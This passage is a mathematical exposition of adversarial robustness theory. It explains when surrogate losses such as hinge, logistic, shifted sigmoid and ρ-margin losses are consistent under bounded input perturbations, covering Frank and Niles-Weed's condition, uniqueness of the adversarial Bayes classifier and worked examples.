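The shifted sigmoid is calibrated but keeps falling as margins grow, so minimising it leads to a steep angle that gives most examples large margins but lowers the margins of those near the bottom of the positive segment and their mirror images. Its smallest risk over linear models is well above zero, which violates the assumption about the surrogate.

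The losses in the last two rows do reach zero risk. At 30° the smallest margin is 0.094, so the convex loss must already be zero at margins that the adversary can overcome. The ρ-margin loss is zero only at margins of ρ or more. An error under attack requires a margin of at most ε, where this loss is at least 1 − ε/ρ. The adversarial error is therefore at most the surrogate risk divided by 1 − ε/ρ, and it tends to zero if the risk does. But ρ must lie between 0.1 and 0.109 here, and a learner would have to know how far apart the classes are to choose it.

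These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Bao and colleagues trained linear models on two normal distributions that violate them, and the adversarial error still approached its minimum with the ramp and shifted sigmoid losses, but not with the logistic loss. With the hinge loss, the error came close to its minimum on these data but not on a second data set, in which Bao and colleagues had relabelled positive examples near the decision boundary as negative.

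Bao and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to distinguish the handwritten digit 0 from each of the other nine digits in MNIST, with ε = 0.1 and a shift of 0.5. Averaged over the nine tasks, the adversarial error was 10.3% for the ramp loss, 11.4% for the hinge loss, 13.0% for the sigmoid and 28.6% for the logistic loss. The hinge loss did better on average than the shifted sigmoid, even though only the sigmoid is calibrated. They suggest that the hinge loss performs reasonably when there is little label noise near the decision boundary, as their result under Massart's condition would predict.

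## Exactly which losses are consistent on every distribution

Linear models fail partly because the learner has so few functions to choose from. But the hinge, logistic and exponential losses fail even when the learner may use any measurable function. Meunier and colleagues showed this with a single input at which both labels are equally likely, and Frank and Niles-Weed adapted the example to inputs spread over a ball.

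### Random labels on a ball

Suppose the input is uniformly distributed on a ball of radius R around the origin, and the label is a fair coin flip independent of the input. Let ε = 2R, so that the adversary can move any input to any other point of the ball. With or without the attack, every classifier errs at least half of the time, and a constant prediction errs exactly half of the time. The smallest adversarial logistic risk is ln 2 ≈ 0.693, attained by a score of zero everywhere.

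Now let f_n be 1/n at the centre of the ball and −1/n everywhere else. The adversary moves each negative example to the centre and makes sure that each positive example is somewhere else. Every example then has a margin of −1/n, so the surrogate risk is

R^ε_φ(f_n) = φ(−1/n) = ln(1 + e^(1/n)).

This is 1.313 at n = 1, 0.744 at n = 10 and 0.698 at n = 100, and tends to the minimum of 0.693 as n grows. But f_n gets every example wrong under attack, so its adversarial error is 1 for every n, although an error of 1/2 is possible.

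f_100 assigns the label +1 probability 0.5025 at the centre and 0.4975 elsewhere. The true probability is 0.5, so the cross-entropy is close to its minimum. Without an adversary, the small variation is harmless because either label is right half of the time.

A smooth function produces the same failure without the isolated score at the centre, which may look artificial. One example is f_n(x) = x_1/n, where x_1 is the first coordinate and the norm is Euclidean. The adversary can always reach scores of both signs, so the error is 1. Every reachable score is within 3R/n of zero, so the surrogate risk again tends to ln 2.

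The labels don't have to be random either. In the two-point example from the introduction, the positive example is always at 0, the negative one is always at 1, and ε = 0.6. Suppose the score is −1/n up to 0.6 and 1/n beyond. The positive example is misclassified where it is, and the adversary can move the negative example to 1.6, where it is misclassified too. The surrogate risk is again φ(−1/n), which tends to the minimum. The uncertainty comes entirely from the adversary, who can move both examples to the same point.

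In the ball example, an exact minimizer of the logistic risk must be zero throughout the ball, so it has the smallest possible adversarial error. Consistency fails only for sequences whose risk approaches the minimum. Checking exact minimizers is therefore not enough to establish consistency under attack. Without an adversary it is enough. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that a loss is consistent in the ordinary sense whenever every exact minimizer of the surrogate risk, with infinite scores allowed, also minimizes the error.

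The example also disproves an earlier claim by the same two researchers. In *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification*, Frank and Niles-Weed (2022) stated that if the data has a density, a loss is consistent under attack exactly when it is consistent without an attack. The uniform distribution on a ball has a density, and the logistic loss is consistent without an attack, but it is not consistent under attack on this distribution.

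### The condition

Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) showed that, under the mild assumptions from the introduction, **φ is consistent under attack on every distribution exactly when C*_φ(1/2) < φ(0)**.

The ball example proves one direction. If C*_φ(1/2) = φ(0), the smallest surrogate risk on the ball is φ(0). The risk of f_n is φ(−1/n), which tends to φ(0) because φ is continuous, but its adversarial error stays at 1. We can choose a ball of radius ε/2 for any budget ε > 0, so the condition doesn't depend on the budget, the norm or the dimension.

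Written out, the condition requires some score α > 0 for which

φ(0) − φ(α) > φ(−α) − φ(0).

The loss must fall more when the margin goes from zero to α than it rises when the margin goes from zero to −α. When both labels are equally likely, the learner then has a lower expected loss if it commits to one label than if it outputs a score of zero. A convex loss never has this property because, as the introduction showed, the average of φ(α) and φ(−α) is at least φ(0), so C*_φ(1/2) = φ(0).

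The table applies the test to the six losses from the introduction. For each loss, it gives the surrogate risk of f_n on the ball at n = 10, the limit of that risk, and the smallest possible risk. A loss fails the test when the limit equals the smallest possible risk.

| Loss | Risk of f_10 | Limit, φ(0) | Smallest risk, C*_φ(1/2) | Consistent on every distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1.100 | 1 | 1 | no |
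| Logistic | 0.744 | 0.693 | 0.693 | no |
| Exponential | 1.105 | 1 | 1 | no |
| Sigmoid | 0.525 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| Shifted sigmoid, τ = 1 | 0.750 | 0.731 | 0.5 | yes |
| ρ-margin | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | yes |

The ordinary sigmoid is nonconvex but still not consistent on every distribution, because at η = 1/2 all scores have the same expected loss, including those near zero. The shifted sigmoid and the ρ-margin loss give scores near zero a higher expected loss, so the surrogate risk of f_n never gets close to the minimum.

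### Shifted odd losses

The sigmoid fails because of its symmetry, and Meunier and colleagues proposed to break the symmetry by moving the curve to the right. They call φ a shifted odd loss if

φ(α) = λ + ψ(α − τ), with λ ≥ 0 and τ > 0,

where ψ is a continuous, non-increasing odd function that never drops below −λ and is strictly decreasing near zero. Odd means that ψ(−α) = −ψ(α). For the shifted sigmoid, λ = 1/2 and ψ(α) = 1/(1 + e^α) − 1/2.

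Every such loss passes the test. Because ψ is odd,

½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) = λ + ½[ψ(α − τ) − ψ(α + τ)].

The bracket is never negative, and it tends to zero as α grows because ψ levels off, so C*_φ(1/2) = λ. The loss at zero is φ(0) = λ − ψ(τ), which exceeds λ by −ψ(τ), a positive amount because ψ(τ) is negative. If a shifted odd loss levels off above zero, subtracting a constant makes it satisfy the theorem's assumptions and doesn't affect consistency.

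The ρ-margin loss also belongs to this family, with λ = 1/2 and τ = ρ/2, because its sloping part is symmetric around the point where the loss equals 1/2. The ramp loss with any positive shift belongs to it as well. For linear models, Bao and colleagues needed a shift between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, but a learner who can use all measurable functions can choose any positive shift without knowing ε.

Meunier and colleagues proved that shifted odd losses are calibrated under attack, and they conjectured that these losses are also consistent. They could show only the much weaker result that if a sequence approaches the minimal surrogate risk, its error against a fixed optimal attack approaches the minimal adversarial error. On the ball, for instance, leaving the data alone is an optimal attack, and f_n errs against it exactly half of the time, which is the best possible. This result also holds for the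 unshifted sigmoid, because the proof doesn't use the shift. They suspected that the shift was what was needed for consistency.

The theorem of Frank and Niles-Weed confirms the conjecture and settles the more general question that calibration analysis had left open when the ε-balls overlap. Meunier and colleagues had shown that every loss calibrated under attack satisfies C*_φ(1/2) < φ(0). For losses that meet the theorem's assumptions, that inequality implies consistency, and consistency always implies calibration. For these losses, **calibration and consistency under attack are therefore equivalent** when all measurable functions are available, even though the classical proof no longer works.

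### Why the condition is sufficient

Let f_n be a sequence whose adversarial surrogate risk tends to its minimum V, and fix an optimal attack (P0*, P1*). By strong duality, V is also the value of the dual problem, so the excess risk splits into three non-negative parts:

R^ε_φ(f_n) − V = S1 + S0 + E.

- S1 = ∫ sup φ(f_n(x+h)) dP1 − ∫ φ(f_n) dP1* is the extra loss that an adversary could cause on positive examples by responding to f_n instead of using the fixed attack.
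- S0 is the same quantity for negative examples, with φ(−f_n) in place of φ(f_n).
- E = ∫ [C_φ(η*, f_n) − C*_φ(η*)] dP* is the amount by which f_n falls short of the best scores against the attacked data.

Since the sum tends to zero, each part does too. Frank and Niles-Weed call this approximate complementary slackness. It extends the two conditions for exact minimizers to sequences, which may have no limit.

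The adversarial error splits in the same way, with the zero-one loss in place of φ. If all three zero-one parts tend to zero, the adversarial error of f_n tends to the smallest error any classifier can achieve on the attacked data. By weak duality, this smallest error is at most the minimal adversarial error, so the adversarial error of f_n tends to its minimum. It remains to show that when S1, S0 and E are small, their zero-one counterparts are small too.

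**Scores near zero are bad at every η.** The condition C*_φ(1/2) < φ(0) enters the proof here. We can write the conditional risk as

C_φ(η, α) = ½[φ(α) + φ(−α)] + (η − ½)[φ(α) − φ(−α)].

The first term is C_φ(1/2, α), and by the condition, α = 0 does not minimize it. Let a be the smallest positive score that does, with a = +∞ allowed. If η ≥ 1/2, the second term never increases with α, so moving any score strictly between −a and a up to a lowers the first term without raising the second. If η < 1/2, moving the score down to −a does the same. For every η, the best score is therefore at least a in absolute value. For the ρ-margin loss a = ρ, and for the shifted sigmoid a = +∞.

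The proof needs a slightly stronger statement, because f_n may not use the best scores exactly. A compactness argument gives positive numbers c and δ, with φ(c) < φ(0), such that for every η, every score in [−c, c] has a conditional risk at least δ above the minimum. The attacked mass with scores in [−c, c] is therefore at most E/δ, which tends to zero. For the ρ-margin loss, the construction gives c = ρ/2 and δ = 1/4, so if a score function comes within 0.01 of the minimal surrogate risk, at most 4% of the attacked mass can have scores between −ρ/2 and ρ/2.

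**The ordinary error on the attacked data.** The same formula shows that the best scores have the correct sign. If η > 1/2 and α ≥ a, then φ(α) < φ(−α), so α is a better score than −α. The loss is therefore consistent without an adversary. Since E also tends to zero, the ordinary error of f_n on the attacked data tends to its minimum. Frank and Niles-Weed remark that this simple sufficient condition for ordinary consistency did not appear to be known.

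**From φ to errors.** Suppose the fixed optimal attack moves a positive example from x to x′, and f_n is zero or less at some point in the ball around x. An adversary who responds to f_n can then cause an error. We want to show that the fixed attack almost always causes one too.

The highest loss in the ball is at least φ(0). Because S1 is small, the loss at x′ is close to the highest loss in the ball for all but a small fraction of the examples. When the difference is less than φ(0) − φ(c), the loss at x′ is above φ(c), so the score at x′ is below c. But hardly any attacked mass has scores in [−c, c], so the score at x′ is almost always below −c, and x′ is an error. The fixed attack therefore finds all but a vanishing fraction of the adversarial errors on positive examples. The same argument with the signs reversed covers negative examples, which completes the proof.

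For the logistic loss, the last step fails. On the ball, where leaving the data unchanged is an optimal attack, f_10 has S1 = 0, S0 = 0.05 and E ≈ 0.001. These add up to its excess risk of 0.051, and for f_n all three tend to zero as n grows. If the adversary does nothing, f_n classifies every negative example correctly, with a score of −1/n. An adversary who responds to f_n moves these examples to the centre, where f_n misclassifies them all. This raises the logistic loss by only 1/(2n), but it raises the classification error by 1/2 for every n. The shifted sigmoid with τ = 1 rules out this sequence at an earlier step, because its E tends to 0.231.

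### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem applies to risks in which the adversary maximizes the same φ that the learner minimizes. It doesn't cover losses applied to the original margins, or methods such as Robey and colleagues', in which the attacker and the learner use different objectives when there are three or more labels. Frank and Niles-Weed note that their proof extends to perturbation sets other than balls if the existence and minimax theorems also hold for those sets.

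The learner must also be able to use all measurable functions. For linear models of norm 1, the result of Awasthi and colleagues still applies, so no continuous loss, including the shifted sigmoid and the ρ-margin loss, is consistent on every distribution. The two theorems don't conflict, because the proof above compares f_n with the best possible scores at each point of the attacked data, and a linear model may be unable to produce them. In their 2022 paper, Frank and Niles-Weed took the result on linear models as a sign that consistency within restricted classes may not be achievable under attack. A network that can approximate any function comes closer to the theorem's assumption, but no fixed architecture satisfies it.

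Even where the theorem applies, it only describes what happens as the surrogate risk approaches its minimum. It does not guarantee that a classifier with lower surrogate risk than another also has lower error. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that a loss ranks all score functions by their adversarial error, on every finite data set and at every budget, only if it is a positive multiple of the zero-one loss plus a constant for each label, which rules out every continuous surrogate.

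The shifted sigmoid can rank a much worse classifier above a better one. Let τ = 1 and suppose that one classifier gives every example a margin of 0.01 under attack. Its adversarial error is zero and its surrogate risk is 0.729. A second classifier gives 10% of the examples a very large margin and the other 90% a margin of −0.01. Its error is 90%, but its surrogate risk is only about 0.660. Both risks are far above the minimum for such data, which is zero, so consistency doesn't apply to either classifier. Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained networks on CIFAR-10 that cross-entropy ranked in the opposite order to error under their attacks. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee to a learner who stops training early or uses the adversarial surrogate risk to choose between two models.

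The negative half of the theorem extends easily to more than two labels. With ten possible labels, the data may contain only two of them, and if those two are random labels on a ball, cross-entropy fails as before. Cross-entropy is therefore inconsistent under attack for any number of classes.

As of October 2026, there appears to be no exact criterion for three or more labels. The nearest result is in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), which proves H-consistency bounds for several families of multiclass losses, including smooth adversarial versions of the comp-sum losses (the family that contains cross-entropy). These bounds limit the excess error within a class H by a function of the excess surrogate risk. But they also involve the minimizability gap, the amount by which Steinwart's minimizability fails, which can be large when ε-balls overlap. Such a bound establishes consistency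 only on distributions where the gap vanishes, so it cannot replace a condition like C*_φ(1/2) < φ(0).

The two-label proof uses a single number η and a single score, and an error occurs when that score crosses zero. With K labels, predictions can flip near any scores where two or more labels tie for first place. A corresponding proof would have to show that near-ties incur a high loss for every vector of label probabilities. It would also need an existence and duality theory for such losses, and the theorem of García Trillos and García Trillos assumes that the loss is convex in the predicted probabilities.

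### The price of giving up convexity

Every loss that passes the test is non-convex. Meunier and colleagues point out that convexity is desirable because it makes optimization faster. How much the lack of convexity matters depends on the model.

For a linear model under a Euclidean attack, the worst margin is y(w·x) − ε‖w‖. This is concave in w, so the training problem remains convex under attack if φ is convex and non-increasing. Replacing φ with the shifted sigmoid gives up this convexity for a guarantee that doesn't cover linear models. But convexity doesn't ensure low error, even without an adversary. As Le and colleagues recount, Ben-David and colleagues showed in 2012 that a linear classifier that minimizes a convex surrogate can have an error close to 1 even when another linear classifier has an error close to 0.

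With a deep network, the training problem is already non-convex, so a non-convex φ is less of a drawback. The practical concern is that its gradient can be very small at large negative margins. At a margin of −5, the slope of the logistic loss is −0.993, while that of the shifted sigmoid with τ = 1 is about −0.0025. The ρ-margin loss is flat at all negative margins. Examples that the network gets badly wrong under attack, which are common early in training, therefore contribute almost nothing to the update. The guarantee applies only if the surrogate risk approaches its minimum over all measurable functions, and training with such a loss may stall well above that minimum.

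A loss can be consistent without flat tails. One example is φ(α) = 1 − 0.1α for α ≤ 0 and max(0, 1 − α) for α > 0, which has a slope of −0.1 at every negative margin and is unbounded, like the hinge loss. At α = 1 the average of φ(α) and φ(−α) is 0.55, which is below φ(0) = 1, so the loss meets the condition. It is non-convex only because of the kink at zero, where the slope changes from −0.1 to −1. The condition leaves considerable freedom to design losses that are easier to train with, but Frank and Niles-Weed report no experiments and so give no evidence on whether a consistent loss makes trained networks more robust.

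Awasthi and colleagues note that minimizing the adversarial zero-one loss itself is NP-hard for most classes of functions. The shifted sigmoid and the ρ-margin loss are close enough to the zero-one loss to have the same minimal risk, so they are probably not easy to minimize in general either. Even partly minimizing the ρ-margin loss is useful, though, because the excess adversarial error never exceeds the excess surrogate risk.

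Whether a learner needs a loss that passes the test depends on the data. A loss that fails it is inconsistent on at least one distribution, but *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) describes the known counterexample as "a single, atypical distribution". In the ball example, predicting +1 everywhere is as good as predicting −1 everywhere. For data with a density, such ties are the only obstacle to consistency for the usual convex losses.

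## When convex losses are consistent after all

The ball example depends on both labels being equally likely. Suppose instead that label +1 has probability 0.6 everywhere on the ball, and the adversary can still move any input to any other point in the ball. Predicting +1 everywhere now has an adversarial error of 0.4, predicting −1 everywhere has an error of 0.6, and the smallest adversarial logistic risk is 0.673. The functions f_n from the previous section still misclassify everything, but their adversarial logistic risk tends to 0.693, so it no longer approaches the minimum.

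A loss that is inconsistent on some distribution may therefore be consistent on the one a learner faces. For data with a density, Frank showed that consistency is determined by whether the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique, where uniqueness needs a careful definition.

### Unique up to degeneracy

Without an adversary, two classifiers count as the same if they differ only on a set of probability zero. With an adversary, such a difference can change the error. In the original ball example, predicting +1 everywhere has an adversarial error of 1/2. Changing the prediction to −1 at the centre alone raises the error to 1, because the adversary can move every positive example there.

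*A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) proposed a different definition of uniqueness. Identify a classifier with the set A of points where it predicts +1. **Two adversarial Bayes classifiers A₁ and A₂ are equivalent up to degeneracy if every Borel set A with A₁ ∩ A₂ ⊆ A ⊆ A₁ ∪ A₂ is also an adversarial Bayes classifier.** This means we can choose the labels in any pattern where the two disagree without raising the adversarial error. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent in this sense.

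In the one-dimensional ball example, suppose inputs are uniform on [−1, 1], labels are fair coin flips and ε = 2. Every ball of allowed moves contains [−1, 1], and together the balls cover the interval from −3 to 3. A classifier has the minimal error of 1/2 only if it gives all of (−3, 3) the same label.

- Predicting +1 everywhere and predicting +1 only on (−3, 3) are equivalent. They disagree only at points that the adversary can almost never reach, and any labels will do there.
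- Predicting +1 everywhere and predicting −1 everywhere are not equivalent. The classifier that predicts +1 only at 0 lies between them, and its adversarial error is 1.

The labels in a region can be irrelevant to the adversarial error even if the region contains data. In another of Frank's examples, negative examples have density 1/5 on [−1/4, 1/4], and positive examples have density 3/5 on the rest of [−1, 1]. Let ε = 1/8. Predicting +1 everywhere is optimal, with an adversarial error of 0.1. Switching any part of [−1/8, 1/8] to −1 leaves this error unchanged, because an attack can't move any positive example to the switched points and can still move almost every negative example to a point labelled +1. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy here, but switching the whole interval reduces the error without an attack from 0.1 to 0.05.

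### The theorem and an equivalent test

Frank's theorem concerns losses with C*_φ(1/2) = φ(0), which include the hinge, logistic and exponential losses and the ordinary sigmoid. **If the data has a density, such a loss is consistent under attack for that distribution exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy.**

The criterion doesn't mention φ, so these four losses succeed and fail on the same distributions.

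The theorem also requires φ to be consistent without an adversary. Frank leaves this condition out of the statement but uses it in both halves of the proof. Without it, the kinked exponential loss from the introduction would be a counterexample. If η = 0.6 everywhere, the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy, but a score of zero minimizes that loss and predicts the wrong label.

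Checking uniqueness directly would require finding every adversarial Bayes classifier. Frank proved that, for data with a density, **uniqueness holds exactly when some optimal attack for the zero-one loss leaves no mass at points where η\* = 1/2**. At those points, both labels are equally likely after the attack.

One direction is easy because every adversarial Bayes classifier is a best response to every optimal attack. It therefore predicts +1 where η* > 1/2 and −1 where η* < 1/2, except possibly on a set of measure zero under the attacked distribution. If the set where η* = 1/2 also has measure zero, any two adversarial Bayes classifiers agree on almost all of the attacked data. Frank showed that this agreement is the same as equivalence up to degeneracy when the data has a density.

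One optimal attack without ties is enough to establish uniqueness, even if other optimal attacks leave ties. In the interval example with η changed to 0.6, doing nothing is an optimal attack and leaves no ties. Another optimal attack moves all negative examples and two thirds of the positive ones to the left half of the interval, spreading each group evenly, and moves the remaining positive examples to the right half. It also forces an error of 0.4, but it leaves 80% of the mass in ties.

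### Why ties decide the matter

**Uniqueness implies consistency.** Let f_n be a sequence whose surrogate risk tends to its minimum. As in the previous section, the excess risk of f_n against an optimal attack splits into S1, S0 and E, which all tend to zero. The earlier proof used the fact that scores near zero have a conditional surrogate risk well above the minimum at every η. For the logistic loss this holds only when η is away from 1/2, but the proof still works if η is away from 1/2 on almost all of the attacked mass.

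If none of the attacked mass has η* = 1/2, then for any small δ > 0 there is an r > 0 such that at most δ of that mass has η* within r of 1/2. Frank shows that there are positive numbers α_r and k_r, with φ(α_r) < φ(0), such that wherever η* ≥ 1/2 + r, any score of α_r or less has a conditional risk at least k_r above the minimum. For the exponential loss with r = 0.1, we can take α_r = 0.1 and k_r = 0.005.

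As in the earlier proof, whenever an adversary can cause an error on a positive example, the fixed attack almost always moves that example to a point x′ with a score below α_r, because S1 is small. If η*(x′) ≥ 1/2 + r, the expected surrogate loss at x′ exceeds its minimum by at least k_r. Since E tends to zero, this can happen only on a vanishing fraction of the mass.

Nearly all errors on positive examples therefore come from examples that the attack moves to points where label −1 is more likely. A best response to the attack also gets these examples wrong. The corresponding argument holds for negative examples, so the adversarial error of f_n tends to ∫ min(η*, 1 − η*) dP*, the smallest possible value.

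The same argument bounds the excess error when there are ties. At worst, f_n ends up misclassifying all of the attacked mass at ties instead of half of it. **In the limit, its adversarial error exceeds the minimum by at most half of the mass at ties**, provided that the attack is optimal for φ. In the original ball example, all of the mass is at ties and the excess error is exactly 1/2.

**Consistency implies uniqueness.** The function η̂ from the duality proof extends η* to every point. Frank shows that {η̂ > 1/2} and {η̂ ≥ 1/2} are both adversarial Bayes classifiers. They differ only in how they label the points where η̂ = 1/2. If uniqueness fails, the density assumption implies that these two classifiers are not equivalent, so some set Ã between them has an adversarial error above the minimum.

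Frank then constructs a sequence of scores that always predicts according to Ã. Where η̂ ≠ 1/2, it uses the best score for φ. Where η̂ = 1/2, it uses 1/n inside Ã and −1/n outside. Zero is a best score there because C*_φ(1/2) = φ(0), so the surrogate risk tends to its minimum as n grows. The adversarial error always equals that of Ã. If any best scores are infinite, Frank truncates them at increasingly large finite values, which doesn't change the predictions.

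### Two normal distributions

In one dimension, Frank gives a method for finding all adversarial Bayes classifiers, up to equivalence, when the data has a density. Each is equivalent to one that divides the line into intervals longer than 2ε. If the densities p₀ and p₁ of the two classes are continuous, a boundary a with −1 on its left and +1 on its right must satisfy

p₁(a + ε) = p₀(a − ε).

If we move the boundary slightly to the right, the adversary gains positive examples near a + ε and loses negative examples near a − ε. At an optimal boundary, these two effects balance. A similar balance condition holds for boundaries in the other direction, and a second-derivative condition rules out maxima. The method then compares the errors of the remaining candidates.

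Suppose the classes are equally likely and normally distributed with means −1 and 1 and variance 1. Only three candidates remain: a threshold at 0, always predicting +1, and always predicting −1. The threshold has an adversarial error of Φ(ε − 1), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and each constant prediction has an error of 1/2.

| ε | Error of the threshold | Error of a constant prediction | Smallest logistic risk | Logistic loss consistent |
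|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.309 | 0.5 | 0.582 | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.460 | 0.5 | 0.688 | yes |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | no |
| 1.5 | 0.691 | 0.5 | 0.693 | no |

For equally likely normal classes with equal variances, uniqueness holds exactly when ε is less than half the distance between the means. The optimal attack then shifts each class by ε towards the other without making them coincide, so the classes tie only at the midpoint, which has probability zero. If ε is at least half the distance, the adversary can shift both classes onto the same normal distribution, so they tie everywhere.

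Suppose ε is 1 or 1.5, and the score is 1/n at every whole number and −1/n elsewhere. Every ball contains scores of both signs, so the adversarial error is 1. As n grows, the logistic risk still tends to its minimum of 0.693, as in the ball example, so approaching the minimum logistic risk does not guarantee approaching the minimum adversarial error.

At ε = 0.9 the same functions still have an adversarial error of 1, and their risk still tends to 0.693, only 0.005 above the minimum of 0.688. The logistic loss is consistent at this budget, but a learner has to get within 0.005 of the minimal risk to rule out, from the risk alone, a classifier that is always wrong under attack. The next section covers how quickly the error falls as the risk approaches its minimum.

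Frank later described the distributions on which convex losses fail as "rather atypical". These normal distributions are not unusual in themselves, but the losses fail only at budgets where no classifier beats a constant prediction. Equal class weights also contribute to the failure because they make the two constant predictions equally good.

With unequal weights, the failure can occur at only a single budget. Frank gives an example on [−1, 1] with p₀(x) = (1 + x)/6 and p₁(x) = (1 − x)/3, so positive examples are twice as common as negative ones. The best threshold classifier has an adversarial error of (2/9)(1 + ε)², while predicting +1 everywhere has an error of 1/3. These errors are equal only at ε = √1.5 − 1 ≈ 0.225, which is the only budget where uniqueness fails. This pattern is frequent in Frank's examples with unequal weights, but she leaves a general explanation open.

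**Equal means.** Now let both classes have mean 0, with variance 1 for the positive class and 4 for the negative class, and equal weights. The adversarial Bayes classifier predicts +1 on an interval (−b, b), where

b = (1.25ε + √(ε² + 1.040)) / 0.75.

The value of b is 1.36 at ε = 0, 2.35 at ε = 0.5 and 3.57 at ε = 1, and the adversarial errors are 0.339, 0.455 and 0.494. The error approaches 1/2 as ε grows but stays below it, because far enough from zero the wider class is still more common after both classes have moved by ε. A constant prediction is therefore always worse. Uniqueness holds for every ε, and so do the consistency results for the usual convex losses.

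Frank also states this result for some unequal weights, but it can fail when the narrower class is rarer. If the narrower class has weight 0.4, predicting −1 everywhere has an error of 0.4 at every budget, while the interval classifier's error rises from 0.356 at ε = 0 to 0.590 at ε = 1. The two errors are equal at a budget of about 0.11, where uniqueness fails.

### When the attack creates the ties

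The adversarial Bayes classifier may not be unique even when one label is clearly more likely at every point of the original data. In an example from Frank, inputs are uniform on [−1, 1], with η = 1/4 to the left of zero and η = 3/4 to the right. The ordinary Bayes classifier is unique except for the label at zero, and its error is 1/4.

For 0 < ε ≤ 1/3, every threshold between −ε and ε has the same adversarial error, 1/4 + 3ε/4. The adversary makes each of these classifiers wrong on a strip of width 2ε around its boundary, and that strip adds the same error wherever the boundary lies in this range. At ε = 0.1, thresholds at −0.1 and 0.1 both have an error of 0.325. They are still not equivalent, because if we start from the threshold at 0.1 and also predict +1 at the single point 0, the error rises to 0.3625.

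In one optimal attack, the ties come from shifting the positive examples in (0, 2ε) left by ε and the negative examples in (−2ε, 0) right by ε. Both groups land on (−ε, ε) with the same density, so the labels there are equally likely. The attack can rearrange the remaining examples within the budget so that the originally more likely label stays at least as common as the other on each side. At ε = 0.1, 15% of the attacked mass is at ties.

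On this distribution, a sequence of functions can approach the minimal logistic risk of 0.619 while its adversarial error stays at 0.4. The nth function takes the best scores outside [−0.1, 0.1], which are about −0.875 to the left and 0.875 to the right. Inside that interval, it equals 1/n at rational points and −1/n at irrational points. The excess error is 0.075, half the mass at ties.

For ε ≥ 1/3 both constant predictions are optimal, so uniqueness fails for every positive budget. Bao and colleagues recovered calibration for linear models under Massart's noise condition. The original data satisfies this condition, but no optimally attacked version of the data does. To guarantee consistency under attack, a noise condition has to apply to the attacked data.

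### Separated classes and data without a density

If some classifier has an adversarial error of zero, no attack can create ties. By duality, ∫ min(η′, 1 − η′) dP′ is then zero for every attack within the budget, so the label is certain at almost every point after the attack. Frank proved that every loss that is consistent without an adversary is also consistent under attack on such data, whether or not the data has a density. The result applies whenever the two classes are more than 2ε apart.

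The earlier cross-entropy bound on the error leads to the same conclusion. For a general φ, the adversarial error is at most R^ε_φ(f)/φ(0), and the smallest surrogate risk on separated classes is zero. The logistic loss is therefore consistent at ε = 0.4 in the introduction's example of two points at distance 1, but not at ε = 0.6.

More generally, φ is consistent on any distribution for which an attack that is optimal for φ leaves no ties. In the example from the section on duality, moving every point to 0 is optimal for the logistic loss and gives η* = 0.6, so the loss is consistent there even though the adversary can move points from both classes to the same place.

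Frank's proof of the converse does need a density. Without one, equivalence up to degeneracy can even fail to be an equivalence relation. In Frank's example, half of the mass is at −ε with label −1 and half is at ε with label +1, so perturbations can move either example to 0. Three optimal classifiers predict +1 on (0, ∞), on [0, ∞) and everywhere. The second is equivalent to each of the other two, but the first and third are not equivalent to each other, because adding the point −ε to (0, ∞) gives a classifier that misclassifies both examples under attack.

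### More than one dimension

The theorem and the test for ties hold in any dimension, but no general method is available for finding all adversarial Bayes classifiers in more than one dimension. Frank shows that each is equivalent to one whose positive region is a union of balls of radius ε, and also to one whose negative region is such a union. It may be impossible for one classifier to have both properties. Frank cites a distribution found by Bungert and colleagues for which no adversarial Bayes classifier has a boundary that a ball can touch from both sides at every point. The one-dimensional method relies on that kind of regularity.

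The test for ties can avoid this problem when an optimal attack is easy to guess. Suppose two equally likely normal classes in d dimensions have the same covariance σ²I, and the adversary has a Euclidean budget ε smaller than half the distance between the means. If the adversary shifts each class by ε towards the other, no classifier can have a lower error than the hyperplane halfway between the means has under attack, so the shift is optimal. Ties occur only on that hyperplane, which has probability zero. At larger budgets both constant predictions are optimal and uniqueness fails, so the threshold is the same as in one dimension.

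For other distributions, researchers have computed individual adversarial Bayes classifiers in higher dimensions by finding an optimal coupling between the classes. Whether this approach can also find all the equivalence classes is open. Frank hopes that uniqueness holds at small enough budgets whenever the ordinary Bayes classifier is unique and the class distributions are regular enough, but no general proof is known. The example with η = 1/4 and η = 3/4 is not a counterexample, because η jumps at zero.

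## How fast the adversarial error falls as the surrogate risk falls

Consistency guarantees only that the adversarial error approaches its minimum as the surrogate risk approaches its own, and training always stops before the surrogate risk gets there. In the example of two normal distributions with ε = 0.9, a classifier can have a logistic risk only about 0.005 above the minimum but an adversarial error 0.54 above the minimum.

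The excess surrogate risk of f is the amount by which R^ε_φ(f) exceeds its minimum over all measurable functions, and the excess adversarial error is the corresponding amount for R^ε(f). A surrogate risk bound is an inequality

excess adversarial error ≤ G(excess surrogate risk)

that holds for every f, where G never decreases and tends to 0 at 0. If a loss is consistent on a distribution, some such G exists for that distribution, but it may approach 0 very slowly. With G(z) = 1/ln(1/z), for example, an excess risk of 10⁻⁴ would guarantee an excess error of at most 0.11, and halving that guarantee would require an excess risk of 10⁻⁸. Frank and Niles-Weed single out logarithmic bounds like this one as the case to hope against.

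### The rates without an adversary

Bartlett and colleagues found G for ε = 0. For losses with C*_φ(1/2) = φ(0), which include all convex ones, let

Ψ(θ) = φ(0) − C*_φ((1 + θ)/2).

Suppose the likelier label at some input has probability (1 + θ)/2. Predicting the other label raises the conditional error by θ and the conditional surrogate risk by at least Ψ(θ), because any score with the wrong sign has conditional surrogate risk at least φ(0). Since Ψ is convex, Jensen's inequality extends this bound to averages over inputs, so Ψ(excess error) ≤ excess surrogate risk.

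For the hinge loss, Ψ(θ) = θ, so the excess error is at most the excess risk. For the logistic and exponential losses, Ψ(θ) is at least θ²/2, so the excess error is at most √(2z) when the excess risk is z. To guarantee an excess error of at most 1%, a learner needs an excess risk of at most 0.01 with the hinge loss but at most 0.00005 with the logistic loss.

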